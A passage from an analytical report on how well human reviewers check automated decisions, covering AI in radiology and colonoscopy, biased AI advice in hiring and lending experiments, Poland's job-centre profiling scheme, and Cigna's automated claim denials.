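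The AI's own performance varied even more. It missed about 3% of clots in the retrospective study. At Northwell, according to the trade publication Respiratory Therapy, 15% of confirmed clots were found only because a radiologist was involved. A hospital that relies on accuracy figures from elsewhere could badly misjudge how many clots its radiologists need to catch.

### The Swedish screening trial

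Neither lung-clot study had a randomised comparison group. The best trial of AI in radiology so far is MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, double reading. In double reading, two radiologists read each mammogram and either can flag it. Radiologists then decide together whether to call the woman back (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*).

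In the AI group, the software first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read each mammogram with a low or intermediate score, and two read each one with a high score. The software also marked suspicious findings for them. Radiologists decided whom to call back, so there was a human in the loop for that decision, but the software set the number of readers for each mammogram without anyone's approval.

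The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the trial.

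| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, and screening still found more cancers without more false alarms.

The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers, and it did. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because that range includes 1, the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* correctly reports fewer missed cancers with AI, 82 against 93, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

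The evidence for the higher detection rate is much stronger. Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore have been found later, perhaps at the next screening, or never. Early detection helps when a cancer is dangerous, but it can lead to needless treatment if the cancer would never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

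MASAI tested the whole arrangement at once, including the sorting, the marks on the images and the radiologists' decisions, so it can't show how well the radiologists check the AI. They may have caught most of its mistakes, or they may have followed it too readily, as in the NHS experiment, but gained more from its correct marks than they lost from its errors. A trial would need more groups to distinguish these possibilities, such as one in which the AI sorted the scans but radiologists saw no marks. A hospital may not need to know which is true to decide whether to adopt the arrangement, but it would need to know before relying on its radiologists to notice that an update had made the software worse.

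AI can also replace the second reader completely. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, one radiologist and an AI read each case, and people settled the disagreements. Sensitivity and specificity were both no worse than with two human readers, within the study's margin. The participants did not seem overawed by the AI. Of the 21 who answered a survey, 15 trusted its information "somewhat", and 12 thought it unreliable because it raised too many alarms about calcifications (small calcium deposits in the breast). Together with MASAI, this suggests that screening can do as well or better with fewer human readings if the AI is accurate enough.

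Radiologists may benefit from AI partly because they can check a mark on a scan by looking at one spot, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests this difference may explain why a trial of written diagnostic cases turned out differently. Fifty physicians worked through complex cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't test Sánchez's explanation, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. The explanation also applies only to marks the software has made, since a radiologist who wants to check that it missed nothing still has to read the whole scan.

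### Skill without the software

A radiologist who checks an AI must be able to read scans without it. Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that such skills would fade with disuse, but direct evidence from medicine is scarce. Sánchez searched the literature up to August 2026 and found only one study that measured this loss of skill. It concerned colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera.

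Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Sánchez describes, used records from four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the video. They compared procedures that 19 experienced doctors carried out without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4% after it (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

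The decline may have other explanations. The study was not randomised, so the patients who had unassisted procedures may have differed between the two periods. Detection may also have been falling already, or may vary with the season. Even if the software caused the decline, three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for the software to highlight something, and searched less actively without it. That habit might be easier to reverse than losing the skill, but the consequences are the same for a patient whose adenoma the doctor missed.

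In a randomised trial with 685 patients, the same kind of software raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital using it could therefore find more adenomas overall while its doctors became worse at finding them alone, and it might notice the decline only when the software failed or was unavailable.

Nobody knows whether the same happens to radiologists. The decline in rejected lung-clot alerts isn't evidence either way, because nobody measured how well those radiologists read without the software after it arrived. The question will matter more for radiologists who train with AI from the start. The doctors in the Polish study had practiced for years without AI, and so had most of the NHS readers who still missed cancers that the AI didn't flag.

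## Recruiters and loan officers given biased advice

The AI Act relies on recruiters and loan officers, most of whom make decisions with advice from an algorithm, to stop biased advice. But nobody can check a job application for discrimination the way a second radiologist can check a scan for a missed cancer, because a rejected woman's file doesn't show how the employer treated similar men.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

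The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human overseers correct a biased system. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in three stages. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany did two tasks. In one, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. In the other, they learned that a loan of 100 points would grow to 300, and decided how many points they would return to the lender.

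The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well, using each applicant's age, education, income and "interview score", which came from a short questionnaire about the task. The discriminatory version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" version left both out.

Finally, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in the two countries each looked at 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. They earned more if the people they chose did more sums or repaid more. 460 of them worked without AI, 474 with the fair AI and 477 with the discriminatory one. Both AI groups saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade, and the researchers told them plainly whether their AI took gender and nationality into account.

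To measure discrimination, Gaudeul and colleagues estimated how much gender and nationality affected a choice between applicants who were otherwise alike. In simplified form:

chance of choosing the first applicant = 0.5 + gG + nN + effects of other differences

G is 1 if the first applicant is a woman and the second a man, −1 if the reverse, and 0 if they have the same gender. Similarly, N is 1 if the first applicant is Italian and the second German, −1 if the reverse, and 0 if they have the same nationality. If g and n are both zero, nobody is discriminating by gender or nationality.

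Without AI, g was 0.042, so a woman had about a 54% chance of being preferred to an equivalent man. The figure for nationality, n, was −0.028, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. However, people also favoured their compatriots. Together, the estimates imply that German professionals chose an Italian over an equivalent German about 44% of the time, while Italian professionals chose the two about equally often.

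### What the advice changed

| | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women favoured, about 54% to 46% | No clear bias | Choices moved towards men |
| Nationality | German professionals favoured Germans | German professionals still favoured Germans | Italians chosen less often |

Gaudeul and colleagues chart the changes in the AI groups but don't state their size in the text. Among male professionals, the discriminatory AI turned a preference for women into a bias against them. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes this reversal for the whole sample. It isn't clear why leaving a characteristic out of the AI helped with gender but not with nationality. German participants' preference for Germans may have been stronger to begin with.

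Participants were equally likely to follow either AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, reasonably concludes that human oversight alone doesn't prevent discrimination, but it leaves out how little people followed either system. Even when the AI's overall grades differed by two steps, the largest gap in the experiment, participants chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, which is hardly automation bias. The discriminatory AI still shifted the results because a small effect in the same direction adds up over thousands of choices.

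Ignoring the advice didn't make recruiters accurate either. Those without AI chose applicants who managed 59 sums on average, no better than a random choice, and those with either AI chose applicants who managed 60. If they had followed the discriminatory AI, their choices would have averaged 65, compared with 61 for the fair one. These figures may overstate the AI's accuracy, since the researchers had trained it on the same applicants. Still, they suggest a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because the version that used gender and nationality predicted better.

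Warning participants that relying on the discriminatory AI could lead them to discriminate had no visible effect. They rated it as just as fair as the other AI. How much participants said they relied on the AI was unrelated to how often they followed it.

Gaudeul and colleagues tested whether a fair AI could make discrimination more precise by giving biased people better information. They found that people's stated preferences influenced their choices about as strongly with AI as without it. To see why better information might matter, suppose a biased manager hires a woman only if she seems at least two points better than the man, and the woman would really score 7 and the man 6. An accurate AI shows this one-point gap, so the manager hires the man. A manager who has to guess might overestimate the gap, thinking the scores are 8 and 5, and hire the woman.

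### Why the employer came first

Most of the 13 professionals who were interviewed knew of no organised effort by their company to prevent discrimination, especially by AI. Some said their instructions focused on candidates' performance. They saw themselves as representing their employer, and several would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted company strategy. One German participant said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

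This is partly a matter of who has the authority to decide what is fair. An employee who rejects the AI's advice on fairness grounds may have to explain a lost sale or a weaker hire to a manager, while one who follows company policy can point to the policy. The participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions were right. In the later group workshops, they said that seeing good results from the AI would make them trust it more. Such feedback might improve accuracy, but data on loan repayments and job performance wouldn't show whether they had treated women and men alike.

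The interviews are more useful for identifying possible reasons than for measuring how common they are, because the interviewees were volunteers and only Italians took part in the workshops. In the main survey, participants said that fairness mattered about as much to them as efficiency, but the experiment paid them only for picking good performers, much as many employers do.

The Joint Research Centre also held a workshop with 14 experts, who questioned whether the "fair" AI was fair. Removing gender from a model doesn't remove information related to gender. The "fair" AI still used income, for example, which differs on average between men and women. A recruiter who trusts the label could easily miss this.

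### Sixty defensible rejections

Even a recruiter who cares a great deal about fairness has trouble detecting discrimination when reviewing one case at a time. Suppose a bank's software assesses 100 women and 100 men. Each applicant has one weakness, and the weaknesses are equally common and serious in both groups.

| Weakness in the file | Women rejected | Men rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short time in current job | 16 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
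| High existing debt | 14 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Late payment last year | 10 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Total | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

The software rejects women twice as often as men with the same weaknesses. But a loan officer who reviews the 60 rejections will find a genuine weakness in every file, and a cautious lender could defend each decision. Part of the evidence of bias is in the 80 men's applications that the software approved, which an officer who checks only rejections never sees.

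The catch rate doesn't work well here, because measuring it requires someone to identify the wrong outputs. If the software had treated women as it treated men, it would have rejected 20 fewer women, but nothing in the files shows which 20. An officer who tried to correct the bias by overturning individual rejections would have to choose among 40 women with equally good claims.

Seeing the approvals too would help only if the officer saw enough of them. Among ten women and ten men, we would expect the software to reject about four women and two men. But if it treated everyone alike and rejected 30% of applicants, a gap of at least two rejections in either direction would still appear nearly half the time. With 100 people in each group, a gap as large as the one in the table would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

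The bias in the Joint Research Centre's experiment was much smaller. In 12 choices between a woman and an equivalent man, someone with the average preference for women would pick the woman about 6.5 times on average, compared with 6 for an unbiased person. Nobody could notice this in their own decisions. The researchers detected it because they had 5,520 choices from the group without AI. The racial gap in Allegheny County's child-welfare investigations was also noticed only when someone compared rates across many families.

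Seeing more cases doesn't help a reviewer who looks at each one separately. Jaeger writes in *What You Can Do to Overcome Discrimination by AI*, on the careers site of the Dutch bank Rabobank, that someone who processes thousands of AI-supported decisions a day won't catch every subtle pattern. The employer or bank has to compare the groups, which requires records of approvals as well as rejections. A gap in rejection rates is only a starting point, because real groups may differ in ways that matter to the decision. This problem doesn't arise in the example because the two groups are identical.

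### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may also follow advice more often when it fits a stereotype of the applicant, a pattern called selective adherence. In one respect, this would make human review worse than uniform deference to the system, because staff would correct its harsh outputs for some groups but not for others.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for this in three experiments in the Netherlands (*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, 2022). Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher they saw a short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. Some read that an algorithm had produced the score, and others that human consultants had. Both groups read that it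 was 95% accurate.

In the first experiment, with 605 citizens, few people followed the score. Its source made no clear difference, as 11.5% followed the algorithm's score and 11.9% followed the consultants'. The great majority dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. This is evidence that people do not give algorithms special deference, at least when a clear written assessment contradicts the score.

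The second experiment, with 904 citizens, varied the name of the teacher with the lowest score. She had either a typical Dutch surname or the name El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Participants of Dutch descent were more likely to follow the low score when the teacher had the Moroccan name. The effect did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human advice, so prejudice seems to have affected how participants used the algorithm's advice, but no more than it affected how they used a person's.

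The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found no selective adherence. It ran shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination and algorithmic bias. That is plausible, but they had no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal. Officials may differ from other citizens for other reasons, such as training. They may also have recognised what the survey was testing, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc note that people often hide discrimination in such surveys. The result therefore doesn't show that officials who have lived through a scandal will treat real claimants equally.

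The evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite experiments by Green and Chen in which laypeople followed a risk score more closely when it rated a Black defendant high-risk or a white defendant low-risk. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the AI that favoured men influenced men more than women, as selective adherence would predict. But contrary to that prediction, bias against Italians changed the choices of Italian professionals more than those of Germans.

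### Screening résumés with biased recommendations

People followed biased advice much more closely in a recent American experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations, half high-status and half low-status. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates for interview. The candidates were all men, and each participant compared white candidates with Black, Asian or Hispanic ones. Wilson and colleagues had first checked that the work histories were about equally good.

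Wilson and colleagues simulated the AI's recommendations. For the moderate level of bias, they copied the rates at which real language models favored white candidates in a screening test. For the severe level, the AI recommended only white candidates for high-status jobs and only non-white candidates for low-status jobs. Other versions reversed these patterns to test whether people would also follow advice that contradicted common stereotypes.

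Participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate when they had no AI or an AI that recommended both groups equally. When the AI favoured one group, they chose its candidates up to 90% of the time, whichever group it was. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference. Some people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant still followed them in certain conditions.

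The difference from the European professionals' 55% is probably due mostly to the task, though the two percentages also measure slightly different things. The American candidates were equally qualified by design, so a participant who had no other way to choose between them lost nothing by taking the AI's suggestion. Each choice was therefore quite reasonable, but together the choices excluded most candidates of one race. In real hiring, many shortlisted applicants are hard to tell apart, and the finding may matter most in those cases. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review, which suggests that many employers rely on a person to check the AI's recommendations.

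Taking an implicit association test seemed to help. The test uses reaction times to measure how strongly people link racial groups with high or low status. Participants who took it first were up to 13% more likely to select candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports this as a 13% drop in bias, which is broader than the paper's result. Because participants took the test just before the task, the experiment can't show whether a yearly training session would have the same effect.

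*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models' hiring recommendations differed by gender in several ways. It tested the models without human reviewers, so it doesn't show how much of this bias a recruiter would pass on.

### Discretion at a German bank

A bank may give its staff much less room to correct the system than these experiments did. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), based partly on interviews with people in the industry, describes a traffic-light system common in Germany. The bank's software combines an outside credit score with its own rules. Green means approval, red means rejection, and only yellow cases go to a risk analyst, who examines the applicant's finances and decides. Most of these systems follow fixed if-then rules and don't learn from data.

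Front-desk staff advise customers, help them avoid errors on the form and can see the scores, but they have no authority over clear cases. One adviser recalled an exception for parents on parental leave, whom he would never have expected to qualify for a mortgage. The software had treated their temporary drop in income as permanent, but a caseworker thought their situation understandable and told him to process the application manually.

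This is a good use of discretion, but it depends on someone noticing the case and knowing whom to ask. An applicant with an equally good explanation may get a red light if they apply online or have a less helpful adviser. Staff can also be prejudiced about people's circumstances, as HIIG acknowledges, so exceptions could favour one group over another.

The traffic light also limits what analysts can learn about the system. If its rules wrongly turn one group's applications red, those applications never reach an analyst, and the yellow cases may look balanced. HIIG found that nobody involved has a complete view of the process, and that some employees didn't know whether their system used fixed rules or AI. An analyst in this position can save an unusual applicant from rejection, but is unlikely to notice if the bank turns away too many women.

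## Job-centre counsellors who could override a profile

From May 2014 to June 2019, all of Poland's roughly 340 job centres had to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined what help each person could get. Counsellors received a finished classification of each person that they could accept or change, whereas the recruiters and loan officers in the experiments above chose between applicants with a recommendation in front of them. Counsellors rarely changed a profile, although they were critical of the system.

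### From the interview to the profile

The labour ministry began work on profiling in 2012, when more than two million people in Poland were out of work and job centres could help only a small share of them. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, about 90% of the unemployed belonged to groups with legal priority, which left staff to choose among them. The ministry wanted more control over those choices. Its system worked in four steps:

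1. The software answered 8 of 24 questions from the person's registration record, including age, sex, education and time out of work.
2. A counsellor interviewed the person and chose answers to the other 16 questions from fixed lists. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the lists so that people could not tailor their replies.
3. The software gave the answers between 0 and 8 points, with more points for people it treated as harder to employ. It added up the points for "distance from the labour market" and "readiness to enter or return to the labour market", weighted them and compared the result with fixed cut-offs.
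4. The software proposed a profile, and the counsellor accepted or changed it.

| Profile | Share of the unemployed | Help available | Longest action plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, most employable | 2–5% | Job placement and some other services, such as a grant to start a business; profile II services if justified | 180 days |
| II | About two-thirds | The full range, if the centre had the money | 540 days |
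| III, least employable | About 30% | No regular programmes, only special or outsourced ones that centres hardly ever ran | 720 days |

The shares come from AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the scheme's abolition. *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020) gives a higher average of 80% for profile II. People with a chronic illness, a disability or an addiction often ended up in profile III, where the least help was available.

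By law, a profile should have suited the person's needs, but the ministry set the cut-offs to produce chosen proportions rather than by studying needs. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found internal documents showing that it adjusted the formula until 20% of people in a pilot fell into profile I, 60% into profile II and 20% into profile III. In 2015 it quietly changed the target to 15, 70 and 15%, which it expected to affect more than a tenth of the unemployed. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) adds that the data on the unemployed were unreliable and that the designers misapplied their psychometric model.

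This makes it impossible to calculate a catch rate for the counsellors. A defendant who misses a court date has done what the risk score was meant to predict, but nothing that happened to an unemployed person later could show that they had belonged in profile II. For the same reason, a counsellor who accepted a profile wasn't necessarily right to do so.

### A gatekeeper who supplied the answers

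The ministry's regulation, *Rozporządzenie w sprawie profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnego* (Minister Pracy i Polityki Społecznej, 2014), required job centres to set the profile with the ministry's software and did not mention a counsellor's power to override the profile. That power came from the software and the ministry's staff handbook, which allowed the counsellor to accept or refuse a profile once the software had calculated it.

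The counsellor was therefore a gatekeeper and not a person on the loop. If a counsellor was off sick, people had no profile until someone interviewed them. Still, the law required very little of this gatekeeper. Poland's data protection authority later objected that the legislation did not rule out profiles based on automated processing alone, so a job centre where counsellors accepted every result would not have broken the law.

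The counsellor could also influence the outcome before the software calculated the profile, by choosing two-thirds of the answers it used. Most gatekeepers lack this influence; an official who signs a finished draft letter, for example, normally has no part in producing it.

### What the 0.58% counts

The best-known figure on these overrides is that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* takes the figure from a letter that the ministry sent to job-centre directors in 2015. The figure is the number of profiles that counsellors openly changed in the software, divided by the number of all profilings.

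The letter covers at most the first 19 months of a scheme that ran for about five years. Those months were unusual because counsellors had to profile everyone already registered as well as new registrants. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur give a less precise figure, below 4%, based on later research, so the rate may have been higher at other times. Even 4% is low compared with the 18% of recommendations that bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode.

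According to the same letter, 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. The two figures are compatible. If every profiling had a 0.58% chance of ending in a change, a counsellor would need about 120 of them for an even chance of making at least one change. In 2014 the average counsellor was responsible for 234 people.

### Why counsellors accepted the result

In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors skipped some of the questions, especially when they thought they already knew the answer. Many interviews took place in shared offices, where people might not want to talk about an illness or a criminal record.

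Counsellors could accept a profile with no further effort, but had to type a justification to change it. The software also warned them that it recorded all changes, which the ministry could see. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. It was therefore safer for a counsellor to accept an unsuitable profile from the software than to choose one themselves.

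The official guidance was not much help. The ministry wanted counsellors to have the final say, but it also wanted all job centres to make decisions in the same way, and every override worked against that. One reason its handbook gave for changing a profile was a mismatch between a person's attitude and their answers, which invited counsellors to look for dishonesty more than for unmet needs. Flaszyńska thinks the training did not stress enough that the system was an aid. Staff complained that profiles prevented them from helping people, although they could have changed the profiles themselves.

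Managers had an interest in who got help, because job centres that placed more people in work received extra money, which they could pay out as staff bonuses. One manager told the researchers that staff should use the exception for profile I to offer training to motivated people, a practice the manager called "picking raisins", because it improved the centre's results.

Moving someone out of profile III could also create work for counsellors. In one centre, they met people in profile II as often as once a week and people in profile III as rarely as twice a year. A counsellor there called it "a big plus" not to have to take care of the people in profile III, which left time for those the counsellor thought they could help. This is understandable, since counsellors had hundreds of people to look after, but it gave them a reason to leave a doubtful profile III unchanged.

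### Changing the answers instead

Some counsellors got the profile they wanted without openly correcting the algorithm. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes hidden ways of doing this, such as choosing the interview answers with the result in mind.

The questionnaire left counsellors plenty of discretion. For example, one question was what people were ready to do to improve their chances of finding a job, and one option was to commute more than an hour and a half each way. Suppose a woman replies that she would do so if the pay were good enough. The counsellor could defensibly tick the option or leave it blank. If her score is close to the cut-off between profiles II and III, that choice may decide whether she can apply for training. A counsellor who wants her to have that chance can tick the box and accept the software's proposed profile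 without writing a justification.

Override statistics leave out cases in which counsellors choose answers to obtain a particular profile. Suppose that in 1,000 interviews, counsellors openly change 6 profiles and do this in another 60. They have determined the outcome in 66 cases, or 6.6%, but the ministry's records show an override rate of 0.6%, because the other 60 look like agreement with the software. Nobody has counted how often counsellors in Poland did this, so the true figure could be well above the official rate or only slightly above it.

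Interpretation is also hard to distinguish from manipulation. The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 answers to choose from, none of them homelessness. One counsellor chose "too much competition" if a homeless person's main problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and a lack of "job search skills and self-presentation" if it seemed to be hygiene. Counsellors like this one had to make something up because the software required an answer to every question.

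This hidden discretion did not always help people. Some counsellors made sure that homeless people ended up in profile III whatever their score, which excluded them from most programmes. Others, according to HIIG, adjusted the profile to what the person expected. Changing the answers left no trace, whereas an open override left a reason that a supervisor could read. The person concerned could not object to the changed answers because they never saw which boxes the counsellor had ticked.

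Unemployed people influenced the answers too. Flaszyńska reports that the questionnaire eventually circulated online, and that some people chose answers that would put them in profile III so the job centre would leave them alone. More resourceful people could aim for profile II and its wider range of help. By then, a profile could reflect the counsellor's wishes, the unemployed person's wishes or honest answers, and the records did not show which.

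### Organisation or psychology

Research on why people accept a machine's output has focused on the limits of human judgment, such as automation bias. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025, *Journal of European Social Policy*) argues that this leaves out the setting in which welfare staff work, and names four kinds of influence on their oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The evidence comes from the same Polish system, so the article develops the earlier explanation but does not test it in a second country.

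The Polish evidence counts against automation bias as the main cause. The counsellors were critical of the algorithm, and those who picked answers to get a different profile were not deferring to it. Use of the system also varied with the culture of the local office, even though all offices had the same software. In many offices the computer's result was effectively the decision, while in others it was only one part of a broader assessment.

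Kentucky's bail judges and Allegheny County's child-welfare supervisors also had to give reasons for departing from recommendations, but they overrode them far more often than the Polish counsellors did, so that requirement alone doesn't explain the Polish rate. The judges and supervisors had clear authority over the decision, whereas the counsellors had a few minutes per person and a warning on the screen. The comparison is rough, since the Allegheny supervisors had to give reasons only in the highest-risk cases, and the three systems may have been wrong at very different rates.

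Organisational and psychological causes are also hard to separate fully. EDPS points out that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right. An employer can increase that fear by logging every override, or reduce it by supporting staff who make reasonable ones. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automation in welfare services, reports that new systems often come with changes to caseworkers' tasks and responsibilities. A job centre that wanted more overrides could therefore probably do more by changing the workload and the rules than by warning counsellors about automation bias.

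### How the scheme ended

The ministry had refused to publish the profiling questions and scoring rules, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained them after a court ruled in 2016 that they were public information. In a ministry survey of 327 job centres that year, 44.6% said that profiling did not help them target support better, and 87.8% considered the list of services for each profile unsuitable. The state audit office found that in most of the centres it inspected, unemployed people had trouble understanding some of the questions. The office also criticised the scoring as potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to profile III.

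Poland's human rights commissioner brought the decisive challenge to the scheme before the Constitutional Tribunal. The unanimous judgment, Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), struck down the provision that let the minister decide by regulation how to set profiles, because the constitution requires a statute to govern the collection of such personal data. The Tribunal allowed the provision to stay in force for another 12 months.

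The ruling did not depend on whether counsellors were a real check. The commissioner had also complained that people had no adequate way to appeal against a profile, but the Tribunal held that the constitution did not require a separate appeal. The minister had argued that an appeal body would have to assess an interview that had not been recorded. That was a fair practical objection, but the lack of a recording also meant that nobody could later check whether a counsellor had ticked the right answers.

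Parliament abolished profiling in April 2019, and job centres stopped assigning profiles in mid-June. Staff could still use the questionnaire, with its two scales calculated as before, but they no longer had to produce a score. When Flaszyńska asked job centres in January 2020 whether they could still identify people who were far from finding work, all 317 that replied said they could. Many added that lower unemployment had given counsellors more time for each person. One centre had kept the old groups without the software, marking people A for profile I, B or C for profile II and D for profile III.

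## Approvals given in seconds: insurance denials and military targets

The Polish counsellors had about five minutes for each interview. Doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, reportedly took an average of 1.2 seconds to approve a denial of payment, and Israeli intelligence officers reportedly took about 20 seconds to approve a person as a target for bombing. Cigna and the Israeli military dispute these accounts, in which the gatekeepers checked very little.

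### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care that isn't "medically necessary", but many states require a doctor to review the claim first. Usually a nurse screens the claim, and then a doctor who works for the insurer, called a medical director, decides. Former insurance executives told ProPublica that processing a denial can cost a few hundred dollars. For cheap tests, paying the bill cost Cigna less than denying it.

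In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna had found a way round this more than a decade earlier. Its process, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), has three steps:

1. Cigna lists the diagnoses for which it considers a given test or treatment necessary.
2. After treating a patient, the doctor or hospital sends in a claim with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis. Software pays the claim automatically if the codes match the list.
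3. If they don't match, the claim goes to a medical director, who signs the denial.

Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. One said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One medical director denied 121,000 in January and February. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had cleared.

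Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these denials for a $350 vitamin D test. The test had found a deficiency, but when he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer sided with him seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. His case suggests a weakness in matching codes, since a doctor may order a test to find out whether a patient has a condition. But the second doctor cited his records and still got it wrong, so opening a patient's file does not guarantee a good review.

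Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would stand without further review. ProPublica later reported on a letter to Cigna in which Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a member of Congress, cited a reversal rate of about 80% for appealed denials of prior authorisation, where a doctor asks the insurer for approval before treatment. Nobody has published an estimate of how many PxDx denials were wrong, and the 80% figure can't serve as one, because prior authorisation is a different process and people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't.

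### What Cigna disputes

Cigna Healthcare (2023) responded in July that the media had misrepresented PxDx. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* says the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. A doctor who used the wrong code can resubmit the claim. Doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a denied claim, and the savings go to the employers and other clients who pay for the plans.

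Cigna also points out that 94% of claims in the process are paid automatically. This is relevant to whether PxDx is mainly a system for denying claims, but not to how well the doctors act as gatekeepers, because those claims never reach them. Judging the doctors would require knowing how often they received a mismatch and decided to pay anyway, and Cigna's statement doesn't include that rate.

In its part of a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna says that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but does not offer another. It argues that doctors could work efficiently because the coverage policies already reflected the medical evidence.

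That argument has some force, because a doctor may have very little left to decide when a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the claim lists none of them. Alan Muney, who developed PxDx, told ProPublica that it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. But the stronger this argument is, the less the doctor's approval contributes to accuracy, and a doctor who approves the denial of every mismatched claim has a catch rate of zero.

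In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Comparing codes with a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though a very simple one with no machine learning.

### How many doctors a review would need

Muney said that reviewing each rejection manually would mean hiring many more medical directors. The table estimates how many, based on a full-time reviewer working 320 hours in two months and spending all of them on reviews.

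| Time per case | Hours for 300,000 cases | Full-time reviewers over two months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | less than one |
| 2 minutes | 10,000 | about 31 |
| 10 minutes | 50,000 | about 156 |

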